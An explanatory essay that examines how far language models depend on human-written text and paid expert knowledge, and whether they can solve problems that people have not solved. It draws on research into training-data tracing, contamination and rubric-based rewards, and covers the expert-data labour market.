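# How much language models depend on human expertise, and whether they can solve problems no one has solved

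## What language models learn from, and the argument that this limits them

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers make one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large collection of text. They then train it further to answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks. People wrote most of the text, and they also supply many of the sample answers and grading standards for the later training.

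Language models depend heavily on the human record, which is the text, code and data that people have produced and that developers can use for training. Many people conclude that because a model learns from what people know, it can repeat or rearrange human knowledge but should not be expected to solve a problem that people have not solved. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on how training works.

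### How a model learns to integrate

Integration, as taught in first-year calculus, is an example. Integrating a function means finding a second function whose derivative is the first. The integral of x·eˣ is (x − 1)·eˣ plus a constant, which students usually find using integration by parts, a technique that replaces an integral with an easier one.

Such problems first appear in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The collection includes textbooks, exercise sheets, and forum threads where one person corrects another's sign error. At each position, the model assigns a probability p to the symbol that comes next, and the training program computes a penalty, −log p. The penalty is about 4.6 if p is 0.01 and about 0.7 if p is 0.5. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and it repeats this over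 trillions of symbols. Nobody marks the answers as right or wrong, so the program adjusts the weights to predict a mistaken solution in the same way as a correct one.

Some integrals appear thousands of times in the training data, and a model can memorise their answers. Others appear once or never, and a model can predict those well only if it has learned some of the method. How much it learns depends on coverage, meaning how much of a subject the human record contains and how often each part appears. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* points out that models write much better Python than OCaml, which is far rarer online.

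A model's training data also stops at a date, called its knowledge cutoff. If someone first evaluates an integral a month after that date, the result is not in the model's weights. A chatbot with a search tool can still find a page with the result and work from it, but reading the page does not change the weights.

After pretraining, a language model continues the text it is given, which doesn't always answer a question. Given an integral, it may well produce another integral, because exercise sheets list one after another. Post-training changes this behaviour through chosen examples, human judgements or rewards. A mathematician, often paid by the developer, writes full solutions for the model to imitate, or reads two of its answers and picks the better one. She may also write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer, such as whether it makes a sensible substitution and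 includes the constant of integration.

The answer to an integral is also much easier to check than to find. Differentiating (x − 1)·eˣ with the product rule gives eˣ + (x − 1)·eˣ, which simplifies to x·eˣ, the function being integrated. A short program can check any proposed answer this way without being given the correct one. Such a procedure is called a verifier. Proof checkers are verifiers for formal mathematics, and test suites are less complete verifiers for software.

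A verifier makes it possible to train a model on its own attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. When a verifier gives the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An attempt that passes may be one that no person has written down. People still choose the integrals or write the program that generates them, and they write the checker. The model's first attempts also draw on what it learned in pretraining.

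### The dependence argument

The dependence argument runs from these facts to a limit:

1. A model's competence comes from material that people made.
2. That material holds no solution to an unsolved problem.
3. A learner cannot do better than its source.
4. So nobody should expect a model to solve problems that people have not solved.

Step 1 describes pretraining closely but RLVR less well, because in RLVR the model learns partly from its own attempts. Step 2 is true almost by definition. The exception is a problem whose solution is already split between two literatures, but nobody has noticed that the halves fit together.

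The argument depends mainly on step 3, which is ambiguous. If "source" means the answers in the record, step 3 is false for students, and there is no obvious reason why it should be true for models. A student who has worked through a calculus textbook can integrate functions that appear nowhere in it, because she has learned a method that applies beyond the examples. If "source" means everything that follows from the methods in the record, step 3 is far more plausible, but the conclusion then needs the extra premise that no combination of those methods can solve the unsolved problems. That is surely true of some problems, but others may be open because few people have tried them.

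Being new also doesn't make a result impressive. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025), a commentary from the policy research institute RAND, points out that a short logical chain of well-known facts can easily yield a correct new finding. Finding one that matters is hard. So the dependence argument is only worth having about problems that people cared about and failed to solve.

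### Three versions, and what would refute them

People use the argument to defend quite different claims. The boldest, the ceiling version, is that models cannot surpass human knowledge at all. It usually rests on the idea that a model works by filling gaps between the examples it was trained on. The AI researcher François Chollet, in a remark that Willison (2024) reposted, called language models a big curve fit that works "via memorization and interpolation". Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, used the phrase "manifold filling" for much the same idea. According to a report on Slashdot, he held that AI fills in blanks between existing facts. In *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, Howard compares a model to a curve drawn through data points, which can be very accurate between the points and badly wrong beyond them. He describes models that are clever one moment and unable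 to understand basic premises the next, once his own research takes them outside their training data.

The problem with this picture is that it's unclear what counts as "outside" the training data. A model can set out integration by parts in the style of a tax form, though its training data presumably contained no such document. If every recombination of existing texts counts as inside the data, so does a great deal of new mathematics. If the boundary can be found only after a model has failed, it can't be used to predict which problems models will fail to solve.

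A single clear case would refute the strong version of the argument, that human knowledge sets a ceiling on what models can do. A model would have to correctly solve a problem that people had seriously attempted, without a person supplying the decisive step, and the solution would have to be absent from the human record at the model's knowledge cutoff. One such case would not refute Howard's claim, which is weaker. He allows that a model can go outside its data but says "it won't do it well", and testing that requires measuring how often models succeed.

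The evidence version of the argument concerns what test scores show. A model that gets 95 per cent on a calculus exam may be able to integrate, or the exam, or something very like it, may have been in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. RAND's commentary raises this doubt about scores on PhD-level tests. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati goes further. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* he says that nobody can tell in general whether a system solved a reasoning problem by reasoning or by memory. He compares this to a fitness trainer who asks for ten crunches over the telephone and hears convincing grunts, but can't tell whether the client did the crunches.

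New exam questions would prevent contamination, but their writers would still know that the questions had answers, and known methods would be enough to find them. People have already tried and failed to solve open problems. A model could therefore excel at the exam without having memorized the answers and still make no progress on open problems.

A single solved open problem therefore doesn't refute the evidence version of the argument, since there may also have been hundreds of unreported failures. To test this version, researchers could score several models on solved problems that appeared after their training cutoffs, then give all the models the same list of open problems. If the scores predicted how many open problems each model solved, they would be good evidence, and this version of the argument would be wrong.

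The labour version of the argument is that models may well become good at new fields, but only after people supply fresh expertise for each one. *Large language models are general but not that general*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, supports this view by describing how researchers who want a model to handle a niche in healthcare or finance go through a laborious process of finding or generating data, then cleaning and paraphrasing it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. A typical person generalises more widely after seeing far less text.

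Developers sometimes reply that their systems now make discoveries at the request of people with no training in the field. METR's *Q* (2026), a survey of discovery rates by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collects several such reports but cautions that expertise may still have gone into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the result. This makes the labour version of the argument hard to test. A model would refute it by performing at expert level in a field where its developer had bought no data, hired no specialists and built no practice environment. A steady fall in the expert hours each new field requires would weaken the argument without refuting it.

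### The question in early 2025

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist why language models, which have more or less the whole corpus of human knowledge memorised, have not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on an economics blog, reproduces the question. The blogger recalls quipping in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them, but he was less sure of this by 2025. In April 2025 Patel was still asking the question, and METR quotes his judgement that the models had not, as far as he knew, "made a single new discovery".

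This puzzle counts against the dependence argument as much as it supports it. Patel assumed that the human record already contained the facts and that they only needed to be connected. If models failed to connect them, the limit lay in the models, and a better way of training them might remove it without any change to the source material.

Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, made the strongest form of the negative claim in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2025. He wrote that the models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He excluded narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thought models did more than repeat their training data, which he pictured as a dense net. Nearly every question falls through a gap but passes close to a strand, and the model generalises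 from the reasoning there. He thought models lacked certain mental functions, probably including the ability to keep learning and to plan over long periods.

Wyeth's explanation for the gap held up less well than the claim itself. He had argued that training on next-word prediction makes deliberation across a text essentially impossible. A commenter pointed out that a model can reuse internal results from earlier positions in the text, and Wyeth conceded that this refuted a "fairly load-bearing part" of his explanation. He still doubted that long written chains of reasoning would help much, because he suspected that nobody knew how to train goal-directed thinking effectively.

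Another commenter objected that nearly all humans would fail Wyeth's test too. Wyeth answered, much as Patel might have, that models know far more than any human, which makes their failure more surprising. He also said he would change his mind completely if a model became the main contributor to a correct and reasonably interesting paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, replied with a story he had heard second-hand. A chemist was stuck on one step of a synthesis and could not find help online. He asked a language model, which gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a change to the setup that worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it came from the internet, but he could not find it there even when he searched using the details. Demski concluded only that the number of novel insights from language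 models was above zero, and asked readers for better cases.

He also had a reason to expect some. In one experiment he cited, researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris and use that fact to answer other questions. The answer was spread across all the training examples, and no single one contained it. Step 2 of the dependence argument does not account for this possibility. Demski admitted that the setup was artificial and that people already knew where Paris was.

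Readers offered cases that proved hard to settle. Google's AI "co-scientist" had reportedly proposed a hypothesis about drug-resistant bacteria that a research team had confirmed but not yet published. One reader then found that the team had apparently published a related result and given it to the system. Another reader cited FunSearch, in which a model wrote millions of programs and an evolutionary search kept the best. FunSearch found a mathematical object of a size that had already interested people before the search. The reply was that the model had served as one component of a larger system. Wyeth said in the discussion that a proof of any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had constructed the conjecture for that purpose.

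The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, gave Patel a different kind of answer. A model's weights are frozen after training, so it resembles a person with amnesia, "trapped in their prior knowledge", and it runs only when someone prompts it. Gwern proposed a background loop that draws two random facts from memory, has one model look for a connection, has a second model judge whether the result is interesting, and stores the results that pass. Almost every pair would be worthless, and he guessed that the loop could multiply costs by up to twenty. The scheme works only if judging an idea is easier than having one. This is true of integrals, which can be checked by differentiating. Whether a model can recognise a good hypothesis in biology is much less clear, and Gwern wondered whether outside reviewers would have to vet the results.

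Results from 2026 have changed this debate. METR counts three problems from long-standing lists that were solved with the help of AI that year, and gives the move to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as one possible explanation.

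## How far a model's answers can be traced to its training text

Step 1 of the dependence argument, that a model's competence comes from material people made, is broadly true of pretraining, but a single answer can draw on that material in more than one way.

Suppose someone asks how long a lift rising at 7 feet per second would take to climb the height of Mount Everest. A correct answer divides the height, 29,029 feet, by 7 to get 4,147 seconds, or about 69 minutes. The model couldn't have worked out the height by reasoning, so it must have learned it from text. Many school exercises show how to divide a distance by a speed, but with other numbers. The model has to combine the height with this procedure, since probably no document gives 4,147 seconds as a time for climbing Everest.

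The theorists Kalai and Vempala drew a similar distinction, between arbitrary facts and facts that follow from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) explains this distinction and extends Kalai and Vempala's theory of facts seen only once in training. The publication year of *The Shining* is arbitrary, so a learner has to read it somewhere. But a learner can use a rule to tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without ever having seen the two numbers together.

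### How often a fact appears

One way to test whether a model gets its facts from its training text is to see whether it does better on facts that appear there more often. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about which city Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, got about 25 per cent of questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000.

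The count is rough, because only a third of a sample of 300 matched documents contained enough information to answer the question. Questions about rare facts could also just be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then deleted every matching document for a sample of questions and trained a second model on what remained. The deleted documents made up about 30 per cent of the training text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many matching documents, which is good evidence that the documents cause the accuracy.

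At the time, making models bigger did not seem to help much with rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often people write about a subject. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, a model with 20 billion weights scored 16 per cent and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19 per cent. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 also did worse on obscure subjects. It correctly answered 40 per cent of questions about popular subjects, 33 per cent about middling ones and 19 per cent about obscure ones.

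*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested how well models answer questions when the answer is missing from their training text. It used nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of about 97 million web documents, and sorted test questions by whether any document in the collection answered them. A model with 1.9 billion weights correctly answered 19.6 per cent of questions from Google searches when the answer was in the collection, and 0.8 per cent when it wasn't. Among questions with an answer in the collection, accuracy was more than twice as high for those answered by more than fifty documents as for those answered by one to five. Step 1 is therefore close to literally true for arbitrary facts.

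A model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model the passage leading up to a fact and counted the fact as encoded if the model could supply the missing detail. They then asked four questions about the same fact without the passage, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig there.

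GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they could not recall 25 to 33 per cent unless they reasoned before answering. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. The rates at which these models had encoded popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but the rates at which they could recall them often differed by more than 25. The older studies could not distinguish facts that a model had not stored from facts that it had stored but could not recall, so they probably overstated how much the models had failed to store. The facts came from Wikipedia, though, which developers are likely to favour as a source, so the result may not hold for facts that appear only in obscure archives.

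This suggests one possible answer to Dwarkesh Patel's question of why models had not connected the many things they know. A model might have learned both facts needed for a discovery but be able to recall each one only in a context like the one where it learned it. Calderon and colleagues did not test this, and they used only facts that people already knew.

Outsiders can't repeat Gu's test on GPT-5, because companies generally don't disclose what they train on. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of 32 models, instead uses counts from a public collection and presents its results only as associations. Such counts are a reasonable substitute, because Kandpal and colleagues found that ranking trivia questions by number of relevant documents gave nearly the same order in five public collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A company's private training data could still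 differ in the specialised fields where new discoveries would come from.

### Whether models learn procedures

If a model has learned a procedure, its accuracy shouldn't depend much on how common the particular numbers are in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, two worked examples and then asked it for products such as 23 × 18. Its accuracy was almost 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the rarest tenth. It did more than 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in its training text.

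Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. This probably explains part of the gap, but not why a model would succeed with 24 and fail with 23. For addition, the gap was about 17 points and the model was right 88 per cent of the time overall, so it seems to have learned addition much more completely than multiplication.

GPT-J had to give the product at once, without any written working. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied models that write out their steps, and asked which training documents had made those steps more likely. The direct way to find out is to remove one document, train the model again and compare the two versions, which would cost far too much to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the outcome without retraining. The estimate for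 a document x is

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, L for the training penalty on the document, and f for the log-probability that the model gives to the answer. The gradient ∇L(x, θ) is the direction in which the penalty on the document rises fastest. If the document counted slightly more in training, the weights would move roughly the opposite way, by −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ), where H describes how the total penalty curves around the current weights. Multiplying that movement by ∇f(θ) gives the change in the answer's log-probability. A high positive score means that the document made the answer more likely, and that removing it would make the answer less likely.

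H has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so the researchers had to approximate it heavily. To check the scores, they removed the highest-scoring documents from a smaller set of training examples and retrained. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

The main experiment used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and scored 5 million training documents against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions were easy, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

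For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. For the reasoning questions, they contained it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The sample did contain material that a model could have copied, since a search through part of it found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents outside the top 500.

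The documents that did rank highly mostly showed how to do the task. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included at least one that calculated a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. One was a short JavaScript function that subtracts the coordinates of one point from those of the other and divides the results. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others to a similar degree, which makes sense if the model learned a method from it. For most factual questions, the influential documents differed from one question to the next.

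Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pretraining text, about 2.5 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They acknowledge that the answers might rank highly in the text they left out, but think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also ignored the later training on chosen examples. Because they picked tasks that the models already got right at least 80 per cent of the time, their result explains how models succeed at easy mathematics but leaves open whether they succeed at hard mathematics in the same way.

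If they do, models resemble the student who learns a method from a calculus textbook, and step 1 supports much less than it seems to. The text that teaches a method doesn't have to be written by people. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes models that became better at particular kinds of algorithmic reasoning because they first trained on sequences generated by simple algorithms that people had chosen.

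### Searching the training text

A more literal approach is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all of their training data. To avoid reading through about 4.6 trillion tokens each time, the tool uses an index that lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. It looks up the longest run of words starting from each word of an answer that also occurs in the data. It then drops any run that lies inside a longer one, keeps the longest and most unusual, and shows the documents that contain them. The whole search takes about four and a half seconds.

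*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research into how models work internally, illustrates the tool with an answer about the singer Celine Dion. One match is "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and the next is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". The overview treats such matches as memorised content, but Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a matching document caused the answer. Their caution seems right. The date must have come from some text, but another match, "performing at a young age", is a phrase that many biographies contain and that a model could put together without copying any of them.

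An OLMo model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and the tool found one line of the solution word for word in the post-training data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. Almost anyone solving the problem would write something similar, so the match doesn't show whether the model copied the line or worked it out. It also doesn't show how the model determined that the calculation was needed.

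Exact search can also miss real copying. In tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables in pieces of code, which doesn't change what a program does. This broke the long matches into short fragments that many unrelated files shared. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did far worse than the researchers' own method at ranking the true source near the top.

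### Contamination, altered problems and new ones

Contamination can inflate a model's test score. Suppose 30 of an exam's 100 questions were in the model's training data along with their answers, and the model can solve 60 per cent of questions it has not seen. If it has memorised all 30 answers, it will score 30 plus 60 per cent of the remaining 70, for a total of 72. On a new exam of equal difficulty it would score about 60, so the leaked questions inflated the first score by about 12 points.

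Developers can search the training data for test questions and delete them, but searches for matching strings miss reworded copies. Ruis and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that a large share of many common tests has been found in training data, and that reworded copies can also affect scores.

Another way to test whether a model has memorised an answer is to change the question. A model that has memorised the integral of x·eˣ can recite (x − 1)·eˣ. If the question is changed to the integral of x·e²ˣ, that answer is wrong, but the method used to derive it still works and gives (x/2 − 1/4)·e²ˣ. Razeghi and colleagues took this approach when they compared 23 with 24, as did Calderon and colleagues when they used reversed questions. A fall in accuracy suggests that the model was relying on something particular to the familiar version. It doesn't prove that the model had memorised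 the answer, because the altered question may be harder. The second integral has an extra factor to keep track of, and students also get it wrong more often.

The cleanest test uses problems that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,214 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and only models with cutoffs before the submission deadline. One model read each abstract and wrote a statement of the research problem that was supposed to leave out the solution. Another model saw only that statement and proposed a solution. The best system arrived at something like the paper's method in 75 to 84 per cent of cases by a loose standard, but in only 15 to 20 per cent when the two methods had to be functionally equivalent.

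Even the lower figure is hard to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B judged the matches and was also the best solver, so it may have scored its own ideas too leniently. Some problem statements may have hinted at the solution. A model can't have recalled a paper published after its training data was collected, unless an earlier draft was online. But research papers build on earlier ones, so even a new method may be only a short step from something in that data. Once new problems are on the web, they may also be included in the next round of training, which would make them less useful for testing later models.

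### Why there is no single percentage

The share of a model's output that counts as recycled from its training data depends on the length of the strings compared, so the same paragraph can be measured as almost entirely recycled or almost entirely new. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) uses strings of four to six words because nearly all shorter strings in a model's output already appear in the training data and nearly all longer ones do not.

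Estimates of influence don't add up to a percentage either. If two textbooks explain the same method, removing one may change nothing because the model can still learn the method from the other, but it may not learn the method at all if both are removed. Measured one at a time, each book seems to have contributed nothing. For the lift on Everest, there is also no sensible way to weigh one borrowed height, one borrowed method and one new number against each other.

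Questions about reuse have numerical answers when they specify the model, the material and the kind of reuse. The 0.8 per cent for nanochat, for example, measures how often that model gets a fact right when its training text does not contain it. Researchers can also measure where copied wording appears in an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by an OLMo model and found little copied text overall. Of the copied tokens, 86 per cent were in the model's working, 12 per cent in its explanation and about 1 per cent in its decision. The low figure for the decision is weak evidence of originality, because a decision is presumably only a few words long and leaves little room for copying.

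Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measured whether language models reuse existing text more than people do. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, they compared passages by meaning, so that a paraphrase counted as reuse. They had small open models continue the openings of 1,210 Reddit posts and scientific papers. They then measured how close each continuation came to anything in the training data, and divided by the typical score for human writing that was not in the data. A score of 1 means the model stays as close to existing text as people do. The SmolLM models scored about 1, and their successors, SmolLM2, were slightly closer to the training data than people. When the models wrote without an opening, they stayed closer still. None of these models had more than 1.7 billion weights, so the result may not apply to the leading systems.

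### Human experts also learned from others

That comparison bears on a common objection to step 1, that human experts also learned nearly everything they know from other people. A chemist did not measure the atomic weights she uses, and a mathematician learned integration by parts from a teacher or a book. A search of the literature would find most of what either of them says at work.

The objection defeats the simplest form of the dependence argument, because if learning from others prevented discovery, no expert would ever have discovered anything. Even if a model's facts and methods came from people, it doesn't follow that the model will fail on open problems. An argument for that conclusion also has to identify a relevant difference between models and experts.

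Models may differ from human experts in how completely they learn a procedure and in what they can learn from. A person who can multiply by 24 can also multiply by 23, but GPT-J often could not, which suggests that it had learned the procedure less completely than a schoolchild does. Newer models may have closed this gap in arithmetic but still have it in fields with little training text. Experts also learn things that nobody has written down. A chemist whose reaction fails learns something that was in no textbook, whereas pretraining gives a model only other people's reports of failed reactions, and chemists publish few of those. Whether these differences matter for an open problem depends on the problem. A proof may need only known methods and a lot of patience, while a question about an untested compound needs someone to run the experiment.

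## Expert knowledge bought for training

Experts know much that never reaches the web, often because they had no reason to write it down. AI developers now pay them to write it down, then use the results in post-training. Because this material has a price, a model's dependence on it is easier to measure than its dependence on the web.

### What the experts do

Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, works through Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes how she puts cases from her own practice to a model, sometimes as a patient would and sometimes in a doctor's jargon. For example, a parent might ask whether a child with a fever should see a doctor. When an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe, Chiao writes a better one. Mercor's experts also grade answers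 against a rubric they developed with others in their field.

The job is much the same in other professions. Mercor offers $150 an hour for reviewing a model's legal analyses of evictions, debts and bankruptcies in an advertisement titled *Civil Justice Lawyer*. Experts look for cases and problems hard enough that the model gets them wrong, then correct its answers, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. One of these experts, the University of Leicester mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, writes problems for Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor.

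*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a project in which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. According to the feature, developers pay professionals to write such lists because no automatic check exists for work like a financial analysis or an advertisement.

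### How grades become a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, set out a simple way to turn a rubric into a reward. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

or the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A criterion about avoiding a known mistake had a weight of 0.9.

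Here is how an invented rubric with those weights would score three answers to the parent of the feverish child:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists signs that need urgent care, such as laboured breathing | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| Asks how old the child is | 0.7 | no | yes | no |
| Suggests plenty of fluids | 0.3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | yes | no | yes |
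| Reward | | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 | 1.2 / 2.9 = 0.41 |

In the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a second language model marked these answers, so the physician didn't have to. The model in training made 16 attempts at each question. The training method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and makes the better attempts more likely. The model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts get the same reward, as they do when every answer is perfect.

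Answer B scores above the table's average reward of 0.62, so training would make the model more likely to recommend aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as brittle. They got better results when the marking model read the whole rubric and gave one overall score.

### How much developers buy

An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Gold that the industry was worth at least $17 billion. Most of the more detailed figures come from the companies themselves and are hard to reconcile.

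In November 2025 Mercor was paying experts more than $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. By September 2026 Mercor said on its website that it was paying over $4 million a day, at an average of $111 an hour, Dagens PS reported. That works out to about 36,000 paid hours a day. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) mentions a paediatrician who works ten hours a week for Mercor. If those hours are typical, the company is paying about 25,000 people, close to the 30,000 a week it has claimed elsewhere.

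Mercor's chief executive has since given a far larger number, writing in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts in the company's network earn money by training models (Foody, 2026). If five million people shared $4 million a day, each would get 80 cents, so the figure probably includes everyone who has ever signed up. Foody was announcing that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, and had an obvious reason to make the network sound large.

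Most of the money comes from a few AI developers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build foundation models, and it pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information. Surge AI's annual revenue had passed $1 billion by mid-2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

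Pay varies widely. Recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour in October 2026, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports a listing for psychiatrists at up to $350. Surge AI has offered heads of start-ups as much as $1,000 an hour. These are advertised rates, and the work can stop without notice. The average for all AI trainers is $31, according to Mercor's own survey of pay data.

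### Patel's argument from the spending

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees this spending as evidence that models generalise badly. He describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for skills such as financial modelling in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use before they start work. If models would soon be able to learn on the job, he argues, training them in these skills beforehand would be pointless. Developers are doing it anyway, which suggests that they expect models to go on generalising badly.

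Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way and she does many other small tasks that are just as particular. Building a training programme for each task would cost more than it saved, whereas a human worker can learn them from experience and a few corrections.

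This is the labour version of the dependence argument, but a developer's spending on expert knowledge is weak evidence of what it expects in the long term. Even a developer that expects models to learn much better in three years has customers who want a model that can use Excel now. Patel himself expects that within a decade or two AI will learn as people do.

Patel's argument is also about jobs, which require local knowledge such as how one laboratory prepares its slides. A mathematician working on an open conjecture may need very little of that knowledge, so Patel could be right about office work even if models solve many open problems.

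### Whether each skill has to be bought separately

One reply to Patel is that a developer has to buy a skill only once. The civil justice lawyer in Mercor's advertisement would earn between $4,500 and $6,750 for working 15 hours a week for two or three weeks, and every copy of the model could then use what it learned from her. Rubrics are also cheap to reuse. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on 402 prompts with a total of about 3,000 expert-checked criteria, and paid about $12 for another model to do all the marking.

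Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. Foody agrees, writing that no model inherently knows how a particular company does a task. He has a financial interest in this view because he sells a solution to the problem.

The list of tasks would be long even without these local differences. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests of AI systems with a standard list of American occupations, and finds that the tests include 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5 per cent. They include tasks from 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 15 of 60 in science. The map counts public tests, not private training data, so developers may have bought data for many more tasks.

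Another reply is that experts increasingly supply problems and standards and leave the model to find the answers. Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training a model with 7 billion weights on 3,500 medical questions, then tested it on 1,000 others using rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 20.4 per cent when trained to imitate expert answers. It scored 34.8 per cent when it had no expert answers to copy and was instead rewarded for its own attempts according to physicians' rubrics. The comparison somewhat favours the second method, because its training used the same kind of rubric as the test.

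Step 1 of the dependence argument therefore fits this kind of post-training only loosely, as it does RLVR.

Models can also write the rubrics. In the same experiment, a model trained with machine-written rubrics scored 35.9 per cent, slightly more than with the physicians' rubrics. But the model that wrote them had seen a reference answer to each question. With rubrics written without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0 per cent, still well above the 23.9 per cent reached when the marking model graded with neither a rubric nor a reference answer. In this experiment, most of the gain came from having a rubric, and the reference answers added about 4 points.

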